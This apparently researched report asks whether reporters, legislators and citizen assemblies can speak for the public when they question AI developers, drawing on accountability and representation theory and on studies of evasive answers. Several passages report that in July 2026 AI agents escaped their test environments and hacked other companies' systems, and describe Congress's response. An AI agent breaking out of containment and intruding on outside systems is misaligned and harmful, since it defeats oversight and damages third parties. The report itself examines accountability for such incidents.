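# Can journalists, legislators and citizen panels represent the public in questioning AI developers?

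## What does it mean to question an AI developer on the public's behalf?

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that build and release advanced AI models. More than a billion people use AI, but hardly any of them can ask a developer a question and expect an answer. Others do it for them: reporters interview chief executives, legislators call them to hearings, and some organisations gather ordinary citizens to discuss how AI ought to behave. Here, an intermediary is a person or body that questions a developer on behalf of people who cannot do so themselves.

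### What only the developers know

A person can use a chatbot every day without learning what went into it or what its makers found when they tested it. The most systematic record of what companies don't disclose is a yearly index of transparency about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, checked 13 developers against 100 items of information and gave each developer a point for every item it adequately disclosed. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. The drop may overstate the change because the team revised its criteria between the two years, as it acknowledged in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

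The companies disclosed the least about training data, the text and images a model learns from. Authors and publishers want to know whether it includes their work. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the size or make-up of their data, and only IBM named the sources it licenses material from.

Companies are more open about test results, at least favorable ones. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published those results when the model came out. No company disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a good score comes from the model having seen the answers.

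Legislators also question developers after incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). The following month 29 members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complaining that the company had failed to notice the incident for several days and had still not released the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The members cited Reuters' reporting on how OpenAI monitored its tests, so The Next Web slightly overstated the case when it observed that every fact Congress was asking about had come from a blog post by the company responsible. But OpenAI still held the logs themselves.

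Outsiders can see some of a company's internal rules. Seven of the 13 developers had published risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which they would add safeguards or hold a model back. It is harder for outsiders to see whether staff follow those rules under deadline pressure.

Spending on safety is even harder to find out about. None of the 100 items in the index covers it directly. The closest is how a developer divides its computing power among its teams. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed nothing on that or on the eight other items about computing. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, published what their models had cost to build.

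Developers have real reasons to withhold information. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to list training sources, and to competition over computing power. Disclosing a risk can also expose a company to claims from people whom that risk later harms. Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding some information. These pressures do not explain why IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the researchers conclude that much of the difference comes from the companies' own choices. The comparison is imperfect, because IBM's business customers have more use for such details than people who make pictures with Midjourney. Of the 23 companies the researchers contacted, seven agreed to submit a report, half as many as the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

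### What accountability requires

Asking someone a question is not yet holding them to account. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the governance of the European Union, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is whoever must explain their conduct. The forum is the body to which they owe the explanation, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The relationship runs through three stages:

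1. Information: the actor has an obligation to tell the forum what it did, and to justify it.
2. Questioning: the forum can interrogate the actor and challenge the account.
3. Consequences: the forum passes judgement, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result.

The treasurer of a village sports club, for example, presents the accounts at the annual meeting. Members ask why the new roof cost twice the estimate, then vote to accept the accounts or elect a new treasurer. If the treasurer doesn't have to attend, or the members have no vote, they can discuss the roof but can't hold the treasurer to account.

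For Bovens, the obligation can be informal, as with a press conference, and so can the consequences, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Consequences must be possible, but they need not be imposed, and the forum need not be the one to impose them. An ombudsman who exposes waste, for example, usually has to leave enforcement to parliament. Publishing information is not enough on its own, because no particular forum is there to examine it and ask what is missing. Scholars still use this scheme, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later academic text, describes much the same steps as the usual way of dividing the subject.

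Bovens had public officials in mind, whereas developers are private companies to which voters have delegated nothing. His definition can still be used, because he counts courts as forums even though the people who appear before them are not their agents. But a developer's obligation has to come from something other than delegation, such as a statute, the fear of bad publicity or the company's own promise. The four intermediaries differ a great deal in which of these they can use.

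### Four ways of asking

In a press interview, a reporter questions a company's executives or sends questions to its press office. The news outlet picks the reporter, who picks the questions, but the company decides which requests to accept, so it can favour outlets it expects to be gentle. No law requires the company to take part. If it declines, the reporter can publish that fact, along with what other people were willing to say.

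A legislative hearing is a session, usually public, in which a committee of elected members questions witnesses. It often begins with an invitation that the witness may decline, but unlike journalists and citizen panels, a committee may be able to compel testimony. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), committees of the US Congress can subpoena private companies as well as officials, legally ordering them to testify or hand over documents, if the matter falls within the committee's remit. In most House committees the chair can issue a subpoena alone. In the Senate, only one committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair do so without the consent of the ranking member, who leads the minority party on the committee.

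Wilfully defying a congressional subpoena is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. But the Justice Department, not Congress, decides whether to prosecute, and a conviction punishes the witness without necessarily producing the information. A civil lawsuit can produce it, because a judge may order the witness to comply. Lying to a committee is a separate offence. Most statements to committees are unsworn, but as the Congressional Research Service explains, a wilfully false one can still bring up to five years in prison.

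These powers extend to AI developers. Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports that Jim Jordan, chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Altman for information about OpenAI's dealings with foreign governments over rules that Jordan thought might restrict Americans' speech. After the agents escaped their tests in July 2026, members of Congress sent several letters, but no committee had held a hearing or issued a subpoena by the time The Next Web reported on the response that August. Whether a committee uses its powers is largely up to its chair.

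A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to mirror a population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* recommend at least four full days of meetings. Members should be able to question the speakers and choose some of them. A public authority commissions the assembly, and a separate team runs it at arm's length. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, a practical guide, adds an oversight group to protect the assembly's independence. The authority should publicly commit to responding to the recommendations or acting on them. Speakers are not asked to make any such commitment, so a developer can decline to attend. If it does attend, the OECD recommends that organisers publish a recording of its presentation.

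An alignment assembly is a process that gathers public views on how AI should behave or how people should govern it. The name comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which began the experiment in 2023. "Alignment" refers to bringing technology into line with collective values, and "assemblies" to gathering regular people to talk about what they hope for and fear from AI. CIP's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* gives the goal as bringing collective input directly to AI companies and policymakers. Its *Alignment Assemblies* lists the early projects, each with a core question. With OpenAI, the organisers asked Americans which risks of language models they most wanted measured and reduced. With Anthropic, they asked what principles the public wanted AI to follow. Another project was a partnership with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. In all of these projects,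 the organisers question the public, and the developer, if there is one, receives the answers.

The four differ most in what a developer risks by staying away:

| | Who chooses the questioner? | Who chooses the questions? | Must the developer attend? | Must it tell the truth? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press interview | The news outlet, though the developer can choose among outlets | The reporter | No | No oath; only general law, such as the rules against misleading investors | The reporter can publish the refusal |
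| Legislative hearing (US Congress) | Voters elect the members, who sit on committees | The members, within the committee's remit | Not if invited; yes if subpoenaed | Yes; wilful falsehood is a crime, sworn or unsworn | After an invitation, perhaps a subpoena; after a subpoena, possible prosecution or a civil suit |
| Citizens' assembly | A lottery, balanced to match the population | The members, on a problem that the commissioning authority defines | No | No oath | The assembly carries on without the developer and can record its absence |
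| Alignment assembly | Nobody questions the developer; organisers recruit members of the public | The organisers set a core question for the public, and participants guide the discussion | No; it joins as a partner by agreement | The issue does not arise, as it gives no testimony | The project goes ahead without that partner, or not at all |

Only a committee hearing can supply all three of Bovens's stages by force of law, and only when the committee is willing to do more than issue an invitation. The press has to rely on reputation. Bovens left open whether public panels in general amount to full accountability, because they often lack any power to judge or sanction.

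### Obtaining information and conveying wishes

The last row of the table looks odd because an alignment assembly conveys the public's wishes to a developer, while the other three obtain information from one. The July 2026 incidents illustrate the difference. Only OpenAI can say, from its own records, how many days passed before it noticed what its agents had done. But the public has its own view of how closely companies should have to watch an agent during a test, and an intermediary can carry that view to the company.

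People easily confuse consultation with accountability, partly because they use the same words for both. The Collective Intelligence Project writes that its methods can "ensure collective accountability", but they don't meet Bovens's definition of accountability. He made the same objection to the European Commission, which had proposed to improve its accountability by involving more people in its decisions. He argued that such consultation may well make decisions more legitimate, but that it informs future decisions, whereas accountability concerns what an actor has already done. Consultation doesn't require the actor to justify its conduct or anyone else to judge it.

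The assemblies never set out to question anyone, so this is not a criticism of them. Andresen (2023) fairly described them as a pilot of public input in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, published on OpenAI's own forum. The Anthropic project also produced a model trained on principles that about a thousand Americans had helped to write. The problem arises when someone offers consultation as a substitute for answering questions, because a company can listen attentively to a thousand people and still withhold its logs.

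Conversely, a reporter can learn something from an internal document without knowing what the public wants done about it.

Some intermediaries do both. A legislator can ask an executive what went wrong and, in the same turn, say what voters will not accept. Members of a citizens' assembly can question speakers and then write recommendations, but these go to the authority that commissioned the assembly, which may have little power over a developer. The two jobs also depend on each other. People who rank the dangers of AI without having seen the test results are ranking the dangers they have heard about, which may be only those the companies chose to publish.

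Two questions apply to any intermediary, and doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the other. The first is whether it represents the public, by election, by lot or by some other claim to speak for people who may never have heard of it. The second is whether it finds anything out, meaning that the developer gives a specific, checkable answer that was not public before.

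## What entitles a journalist, legislator or panel to speak for the public?

People who disagree about who speaks for the public are often using different meanings of "represent", which the political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated in a 1967 book. Her simplest definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, was that to represent is to "make present again". When an AI executive takes questions, almost none of the people who use the company's products are in the room. Pitkin's categories help describe how someone who is there may make them present.

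### Five senses of representation

Pitkin described four views of representation. The first, which she called formalistic, has two parts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so there are five senses to consider:

- Authorisation: the people represented gave their permission beforehand, as voters do at an election.
- Accountability: the representative must answer to them afterwards. Bovens's three stages apply here too, except that the intermediary is now the actor and the public is the forum.
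- Resemblance: the representative is like them in background, experience or opinion.
- Symbol: they accept the representative as standing for them, as a monarch may stand for a country.
- Acting for others: the representative does what serves their interests.

A defence lawyer has the client's authorisation, answers to the client and acts in the client's interest, but need not resemble the client at all. The four intermediaries also have some of these qualities and lack others. On the first four senses they compare as follows:

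| | Did the public authorise it? | Must it answer to the public afterwards? | Does it resemble the public? | Do people see it as standing for them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | No; an editor assigns the story | Only loosely; readers can complain or leave | Not by design | Some of the audience may |
| Legislator | Yes, the voters of one district or state did | Yes, at the next election, if the member stands again | Not by design | The office supports the claim, though people who voted for someone else may reject it |
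| Citizens' assembly | Indirectly, through the authority that commissions it | No; the members go home when it ends | Yes, as far as a lottery can achieve it | Only if they have heard of it |
| Alignment assembly | No; the organisers set it up, often with a developer | No | It depends on how the organisers recruit | Only if they have heard of it |

Legislators have the strongest claim of the three to speak for the public, but their authority to question an AI company is limited. Jim Jordan, who subpoenaed Altman, was elected by one district in Ohio. A voter in Oregon cannot remove him, and a ChatGPT user in Nigeria has no vote in any American election. Even in his district, voters judge a member on a whole term's record, and few would probably change their vote over a weak question to a chief executive.

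Members of citizens' assemblies resemble the public more closely than members of any legislature do, but nobody can vote them out, and once the assembly has held its last meeting, no body remains to hold to account.

The table omits the fifth sense, acting for others, because it depends on conduct. An unelected reporter who gets a company to say how long it took to notice a fault is acting for the public, while an elected member who spends the allotted five minutes on a speech is not. This sense matters most for obtaining information, and it can be assessed only by looking at the questions and answers.

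### Questioners nobody elected

Much of the theory of representation starts from elections, which leaves out reporters and activists. In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) argued that scholars should study representation as a claim that many kinds of people make, rather than treat it as a fact that elections produce. A senator and a podcast host both make such a claim when they say "the public deserves to know."

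Anyone can claim to speak for the public, so there has to be some way to tell good claims from bad ones. Saward argues in *Making Representations* that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. This test is hard to meet for anyone who questions an AI developer, because the constituency might be everyone who uses the product, or everyone whose job it could change. Most of those people will never hear that somebody asked a question in their name, so their silence doesn't count as acceptance.

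Laura Montanaro calls people and organisations that speak for others without being elected "self-appointed" representatives. Her examples in *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives* are Oxfam, Amnesty International and the musician Bono. She observes that what they do is undemocratic on most standard accounts, however much good comes of it, because nobody authorised them and nobody can remove them. In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, she asks how anyone can recognise a legitimate representative without an election to show whom people chose, especially when several groups make conflicting claims about the same people.

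Many people assume that being close to a community entitles someone to speak for it. Someone who lives there, or shares its members' race or gender, can talk with them more easily and may have to face them afterwards. By that standard, a technology reporter in San Francisco is badly placed to speak for call centre workers in Manila and their union is much better placed, though the reporter is more likely to get an interview with an AI developer.

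Montanaro, in *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination*, adds that such claims give people something to accept or reject. To do either, people need to know about the claim and have some way to object. A news outlet could meet both conditions with little effort by publishing its questions before an interview and asking readers what it has missed.

According to de Wilde, Vik and colleagues in *How unelected representatives are reshaping democracy*, activists such as Greta Thunberg can make citizens feel politically represented, and this increases satisfaction with democracy among marginalised groups. Feeling represented is a real benefit and fits Pitkin's symbolic sense of representation, but it doesn't show that the activist found anything out.

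*Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) offers a way to judge questioners without requiring each one to have a mandate. Jane Mansbridge was writing about elected legislators, and she identified surrogate representation as one form, in which a legislator speaks for people who live elsewhere. It fails the usual test of accountability, because those people cannot vote the legislator out for breaking a promise. But Mansbridge argued that it has its own standards, which apply to the system as a whole rather than to each pair of representative and constituent.

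Her subject did not include reporters and panels, but if the idea is extended to them, no single reporter or member of Congress has to speak for everybody, so long as somebody somewhere asks on behalf of each group with something at stake. The idea also helps identify a fault that is invisible when interviews are judged one at a time. If twenty reporters all ask the same chief executive the same reasonable question, the people who needed a different one have had no representative.

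Interviewers seldom discuss this theory, but they do invoke the public. In *Tribune of the people*, Clayman (2002) used transcripts of American broadcast news interviews to study when they do so. Interviewers selectively presented themselves as asking on behalf of the general public, most notably when their questions were aggressive or adversarial. Clayman argues that a question asked on the public's behalf looks less like the interviewer's own attack, so it is harder to object to and the guest is under more pressure to answer. The practice tends to work, in that public figures generally go along with the aggressive questioning.

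An executive can politely accept a hostile question without giving an informative answer. Clayman's finding also makes "people want to know" weak evidence of what people want. If interviewers mention the public mainly to protect themselves when asking hostile questions, the phrase is a better indicator of how hostile the question is.

### The dispute over blind deference

A citizens' assembly claims to speak for the public because its members resemble it. They are ordinary people who have had time to study an issue, so, the argument goes, everyone else can trust their conclusions. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, the best-known critic of this reasoning, argued in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) against letting such panels make binding decisions.

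Lafont wrote that panels are attractive because they seem to act as both a mirror and a filter. Random selection makes the panel mirror the population, and days of evidence and discussion filter raw opinions into considered ones. But she argues that nobody can use both features to justify following a panel's verdict.

If the filter is what entitles a panel to speak for the public, its members need not be a cross-section of citizens. A panel of experts might decide better, as might one that includes some foreigners or leaves out people likely to be biased, as courts do when they select a jury. If the reason is instead the mirror, the members resemble the public on the first day, but by the last they know far more than other people and many have changed their minds, as the exercise intends, so they no longer hold the public's views.

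If the public is divided, a panel that accurately reflects it will be divided too, and someone outside the panel has no more reason to think that the majority shares their values than that the minority does. Lafont points out that a person who trusts Oxfam's recommendations on poverty relief cannot also trust the opposite recommendations from the Chamber of Commerce. She calls following whichever side wins "blind deference".

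Critics objected that people defer to others all the time. In her reply, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont separated three things that "blind" might mean:

- Politically blind deference: a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin.
- Reflectively blind deference: a person has no reason of any kind for choosing whom to defer to.
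- Informationally blind deference: a person knows nothing about the issue.

She objects to politically blind deference, but accepts that people can be ignorant of an issue and still keep democratic control, provided they have some reason to think the person they rely on shares their aims. Someone who knows nothing about pension law can sensibly vote as their union advises.

One of the proposals she rejects on this ground came from Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren, who suggested in 2012 that citizens with no opinion on a referendum could vote as a panel recommends, without examining its reasons. Lafont imagines a case where this raises a measure's share of the vote from 65% to 80%. The measure's opponents would then face what looked like overwhelming public support, even though much of it came from people who had no view.

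The case for trusting citizen panels starts from the fact that nobody has time to follow every decision that affects them. In *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* (2015), Mark Warren and John Gastil therefore ask how people can choose well whom to trust. ("Minipublic" is the academic term for such a panel.) To trust someone on a subject, people have to judge whether that person is competent and shares their interests. Politicians and advocates are often competent, but they tend to use their knowledge to defend what they already think. Warren and Gastil argue that random selection keeps most of them off a panel, and that studying the subject makes the panel's members competent.

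Warren and Gastil give two examples. In 2004 the government of British Columbia set up an assembly of 170 citizens to review the province's voting system. After ten months, more than 90% of the members agreed to recommend a new one. Most voters knew little about the proposal. Surveys suggest that many of them asked who was behind it, and that about three-fifths mainly wanted to know whether the members were people like themselves. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote in 2005, just short of the 60% it needed. At a second referendum in 2009, when few people remembered the assembly, it won 39%. Warren and Gastil take the fall as a sign that the earlier support had depended on trust in the assembly, though voters may have changed their minds for other reasons in those four years.

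The second example is closer to questioning. Oregon gathers about two dozen voters for several days to examine a measure on the state ballot. They hear both sides, question witnesses and write a page of findings and arguments that goes to every household with a registered voter. In 2010 one panel considered a measure on mandatory minimum prison sentences, which nearly 70% of voters favoured at the time, and opposed it 21 to 3. In an online experiment, 40% of people who had read the panel's page supported the measure, compared with two-thirds of those who had not. Reading the page did not make people more certain, but it made them more likely to think they needed to know more, so they don't seem to have deferred to it blindly.

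In *Participatory Deliberative Democracy in Complex Mass Societies*, Warren (2020) replied to Lafont. He argued that the useful distinction is between warranted and unwarranted deference. People who trust a panel have already judged that its interests match theirs, and they can withdraw that trust. He added that real panels almost always advise rather than decide.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Warren and Gastil recommend following a panel's decision mainly when its members reach a consensus or a large majority, while Lafont thinks that anything short of unanimity doesn't show outsiders which side to take. Lafont has the better case when a panel splits evenly, because choosing members by lottery gives an outsider no reason to join one half rather than the other.

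### Asking and deciding

Most of this dispute is about verdicts rather than questions. Suppose that a citizens' assembly asks OpenAI how many days passed before it noticed that its agents had escaped from their test, and OpenAI gives a number. People who think the assembly was too hostile or too friendly to the company can still use that number without adopting the assembly's values or voting as it recommends.

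Warren and Gastil's reply, that a panel can serve as a trusted source of information, is therefore the one that fits questioning. MacKenzie and Warren's proposal about following recommendations is not needed. Lafont herself does not object to informational shortcuts, and two of the uses of panels she recommends suit the questioning of AI developers well. In what she calls an anticipatory use, a panel examines a matter that the public has no opinion about, perhaps because it involves a new technology, and identifies what people need to know before anyone decides. In a vigilant use, a panel shows that citizens still hold a popular view after studying the evidence. Officials then find it harder to dismiss that view as ignorance, and they have to supply information because the panel needs it.

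Outsiders still have to trust the panel to choose sensible questions and report the answers fairly. If a recording is published, they can check the reporting themselves, but they must still trust the choice of questions, because the recording doesn't show the ones nobody thought to ask.

Lafont's objection applies in full when an intermediary conveys people's wishes. If Anthropic said the public wants the principles that about a thousand Americans helped to write, it would be treating the considered opinion of a few as everyone's. Lafont regards that as usurpation, even when the few are a perfect sample. Anthropic could accurately say that those thousand people wanted the principles, and that would still be useful.

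### What worries the public, and what intermediaries ask

Anyone who says the public wants to know something can check this against opinion polls. Two US polls agree closely on the pace of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the share who thought AI was moving too fast at 63%.

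Public attitudes to AI have barely changed in a year. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. A year earlier, 50% were more concerned, a difference that could be sampling error.

About eight in ten people want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, according to Labow's (2026) summary of the AP-NORC results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Ortutay and Sanders report that most people also rate limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important. About half say the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. In other polls this year, seven in ten people said they think AI will cut jobs (Quinnipiac University, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*,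 2026), and majorities said they expect it to put their personal information at risk (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

Two of the congressional requests to OpenAI can be roughly compared with the public's priorities. The letter from 29 House members about the escaped agents concerned human control, which is at the top of the public's list. Jordan's subpoena concerned foreign rules that might restrict Americans' speech, which is not among the priorities the AP reported. Neither was about jobs. Two requests are too few to prove much, and the letter was a response to a particular incident. A proper test would be to sort every question from a year of hearings and interviews by topic, then compare the totals with the polls.

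Even then, raising the same topics as the public would be a low standard. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main worry was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. A legislator could ask an executive whether AI will destroy jobs, but the answer would be a forecast that nobody can check for years. The legislator would serve Theusch better by asking whether the company has measured how much of a particular job its systems can already do, and whether it will publish the result, although Theusch never put his worry that way himself.

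The polls also leave out issues people have not heard of. Hardly anyone is likely to tell a pollster that they worry about test questions turning up in a model's training data, but this affects whether they can believe a company's safety claims. A questioner who followed the polls exactly would never raise it. Acting for the public therefore requires some independence from what the public currently says, but the more independent questioners are, the less they can use the polls to justify their choice of questions. The risks that people picked out in the alignment assembly with OpenAI could have served as a list of questions for the company.

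### Whether people trust those who ask

Legislators have the strongest formal claim to speak for the public, but the public has long thought poorly of them. Warren and Gastil noted that few Americans trusted the judgement of Congress, and that only 13% of respondents in a 2013 British survey said they could trust politicians to tell the truth. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI, and that 67% disapprove of President Trump's performance on it. These newer figures measure approval, and people may disapprove of how politicians handle AI but still want them to question the companies.

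The test of shared interests is awkward for reporters because some publishers have sold their archives to the developers their reporters cover. Readers cannot easily tell whether such a deal has softened an interview.

People do not automatically trust citizen panels either. *Do voters trust deliberative minipublics?* describes survey experiments on panels in three American states. On average, respondents were unsure about the panels or inclined to distrust them, though young people, poorer people and people of colour trusted them more than others did. Telling people how a panel worked did not make it seem more legitimate, and one result suggests that learning it had heard balanced testimony made them trust it less.

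That is hard to reconcile with surveys from British Columbia, where the voters who knew most about the assembly were also the most likely to trust it. The surveys could not show whether knowledge led to trust, since people who already liked the idea may have learned more about it. The experiments are better evidence of what an explanation can achieve, and they suggest that an assembly questioning an AI executive should not expect its selection by lottery to win over the people watching.

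## How can an informative answer be told from an evasive one?

An executive can talk pleasantly and on topic for several minutes without giving the questioner a single fact. Interviews, hearings and assemblies therefore need to be judged by the same test, or people will mistake the most solemn setting for the most productive.

### Five checks

The test asks five yes-or-no questions about each answer:

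1. Responsive: does it give any of the information the question asked for?
2. Specific: does it contain a name, a number, a date or a plain yes or no?
3. New: was the information unavailable to the public before?
4. Checkable: could somebody outside the company show that it is true or false?
5. Settled: has later evidence confirmed or contradicted it?

Each yes earns a point. The test is original to this report, not an established scale, and the scores are judgements that readers may dispute.

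Suppose a legislator asks OpenAI how many days passed in July 2026 before it noticed that its agents had escaped from their test. "We take security extremely seriously" would score zero. "Longer than we would have liked" would score one, because it says something about the delay but gives no number. "Four days, as our logs show" would score four immediately, and would earn a fifth point if an inspector later read the logs. It would earn that point even if the logs showed nine days and the company had lied, because the score measures how informative an answer is, and people can hold a company to a precise statement that turns out to be false.

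The last four checks apply only to the information the questioner wanted. Otherwise an executive could answer a question about training data with a precise new fact about electricity use and get most of the points. The test doesn't measure importance, so an exact launch date scores well even if hardly anyone needed to know it.

### How politicians avoid questions

Much of the research on evasion concerns British politicians. In 1993 Peter Bull and Kate Mayer published a study of eight interviews with Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock from the 1987 general election. Bull describes the study in *Equivocation*. They compared each question with the response. A response counts as a reply only if it gives the information requested, and as a "non-reply" if it gives none of it. Some responses fall in between, such as an implied answer. The reply rate is the share of questions that get a direct answer.

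Thatcher's reply rate in that campaign was 39%, according to The New World, a British newspaper. In *Slippery politicians?* (The Psychologist, 2003), Bull combined the eight interviews with 25 others and found an average reply rate of 46%. In 26 interviews from the 2015 and 2017 elections, he found an average of 38%.

The list of ways not to reply has kept growing, and Bull (2025), in *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders*, counts 43. Several of them are easy to recognise:

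- Pleading ignorance. When an interviewer brought up London's mayor, who wanted to keep Donald Trump out of Britain, Trump said he didn't know the man. The example comes from Bull, in *Piers Morgan interviews Donald Trump*.
- Modifying the question. In the same interview Morgan asked whether Trump had changed as a man, and Trump replied that "we have to evolve".
- Answering a specific question in general terms. Bott, in a series on evasion, gives the example of Theresa May, who would not say whether Britain should have access to the single European market and said she wanted the best possible deal.
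- Acknowledging the question without answering it, which suggests that an answer is on its way.
- Turning on the interviewer. Waddle and Bull looked at what interviewers did next and found that this worked as a diversion.

Some non-replies are open, as when a politician declines to answer, and others are hidden. When a refusal is open, the audience at least knows that something is missing.

Politicians equivocate partly because of the questions they are asked. Bull draws on a theory by the psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues, who argued that anyone tends to equivocate when every possible answer would do some damage. During the 2001 election campaign, David Dimbleby asked Tony Blair whether he was ashamed of British railways. A yes would have embarrassed the government and a no would have sounded absurd, so Blair said he was "not proud" of them.

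In that election, both members of the public and professional interviewers questioned the party leaders. Bull found that the leaders replied to 73% of the public's questions and 47% of the interviewers'. No-win questions made up 58% of the interviewers' questions and 19% of the public's.

Attributing a question to the public is not enough to get it answered, although the television result looks encouraging for citizens' assemblies. When Jeremy Corbyn led the opposition, he read out questions from members of the public in Parliament. David Cameron answered 23% of those and 20% of Corbyn's other questions, a difference that could easily be chance. Prime Minister's Questions is more combative than a television interview, so the two results are not strictly comparable. They do suggest that asking a plainer question improves the chance of a reply more than being a member of the public does.

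A high reply rate can also mean that the questions were too easy. It corresponds only to the first of the five checks.

### What listeners notice

Audiences often miss a dodge if the speaker stays near the subject. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, showed people a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. Some viewers heard the moderator ask about health care and others heard a question about illegal drugs, but one speaker gave the same answer about universal health care in both versions. Viewers then had to pick the question from four options, so blind guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Among viewers with no special instructions, 88% chose correctly when the speaker had answered the question, and 39% when he had dodged it.

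Rogers and Norton think viewers miss dodges because they are busy deciding whether they like the speaker. Viewers told to watch for dodges did much better, at 69%. In an audio version, when the question was about the War on Terror and the answer was about health care, 70% of listeners remembered the question, and they rated the speaker lower for the mismatch.

In another of the four experiments, a speaker who answered the right question with pauses and "um"s got worse ratings for trust, honesty and ability than one who smoothly answered the wrong question. An engineer who struggles through a true answer may therefore make a worse impression than a well-rehearsed chief executive who avoids giving one.

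When the question stayed on the screen during the answer, the share of viewers who could identify a dodged question rose from 39% to 88%. Any broadcaster or committee could display the question this way, although Rogers and Norton warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" might make dodging easier.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the two other experiments, 54% and 67% of people remembered the dodged question about drugs, well above 39%. The participants also knew something about the subject they were judging. Few viewers know enough about AI to notice when an executive who is asked where the data came from talks instead about how the company thinks about data, so dodges about AI may be harder to catch.

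### How a question limits its answers

Whether somebody has evaded a question is partly a matter of opinion. In *Answers and evasions*, Clayman (2001) examined how people answer and resist questions in more than 100 American and British news interviews, and found that some good answers begin far from the subject of the question. In 1985 an interviewer asked Patrick Buchanan, President Reagan's communications director, how hostile stories about him came to leak from the administration. Buchanan began with leaks in Reagan's first term, and the interviewer interrupted to point out that Buchanan hadn't been there then. Buchanan eventually reached the present, saying that he had seen no leaks since a recent change of staff. Anyone scoring an answer should therefore consider all of it.

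Clayman also found that people signal that they are answering by repeating words from the question. But repetition is poor evidence of an answer, since an executive can say "training data" several times without saying what the data was.

A questioner can also rule out a stock answer by making a statement before the question, according to Clayman's *Questions in Broadcast Journalism* (2007), which draws on earlier work with John Heritage. Thatcher's government had often said that Britain would join the European exchange rate mechanism "when the time is right". In 1989 a BBC interviewer quoted the phrase to Thatcher, said that people took it to mean never, and asked her to define the conditions, which made it hard for her to use the phrase again.

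Other question designs give the guest more room to avoid answering. A reporter once asked Bill Clinton three questions in a single turn, and Clinton directly answered only the second, whether he had spoken to Boris Yeltsin. The reporter had to ask about the first again. Questions that begin "How could you" imply that no good explanation exists. They work more as accusations than as requests for information, so the guest can respond by disputing the accusation.

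### Joanna Stern's questions about Sora

In March 2024 Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* interviewed Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, about Sora, a model that generates video from written descriptions. The headline, which AllSides' *OpenAI Made Me Crazy Videos* (2024) reproduces, credited Murati with answering most of Stern's questions. The exception was a passage of about three minutes on what Sora had learned from. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI's Mira Murati says she is "not sure"* has a transcript of the key exchange, and the answers score as follows:

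| Stern's question | Murati's answer | Responsive | Specific | New | Checkable | Settled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data did OpenAI use to train Sora? | "publicly available data and licensed data" | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| Videos on YouTube? | "I'm actually not sure about that" | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Videos from Facebook or Instagram? | Possibly, if they were publicly available, but she was not confident | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
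| What about Shutterstock? | She would not go into details, and repeated her first answer | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Shutterstock again, after the interview | Yes, the licensed data includes its content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |

Her first answer was on the subject, but The Decoder pointed out that it repeated the wording of OpenAI's own announcement. It was also too broad to check, because "publicly available" could describe almost anything on the open web. Law360's *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI* reports that YouTube creators have since objected to the same phrase in a lawsuit against Amazon, arguing that it "does not mean lawfully obtained".

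The score of zero for "not sure" is debatable. If Murati really didn't know, this was the only honest answer she could give, and a more lenient scorer might count it as responsive. It scores zero here because the public learned nothing about the data from it. Bull counts pleading ignorance as a non-reply for the same reason.

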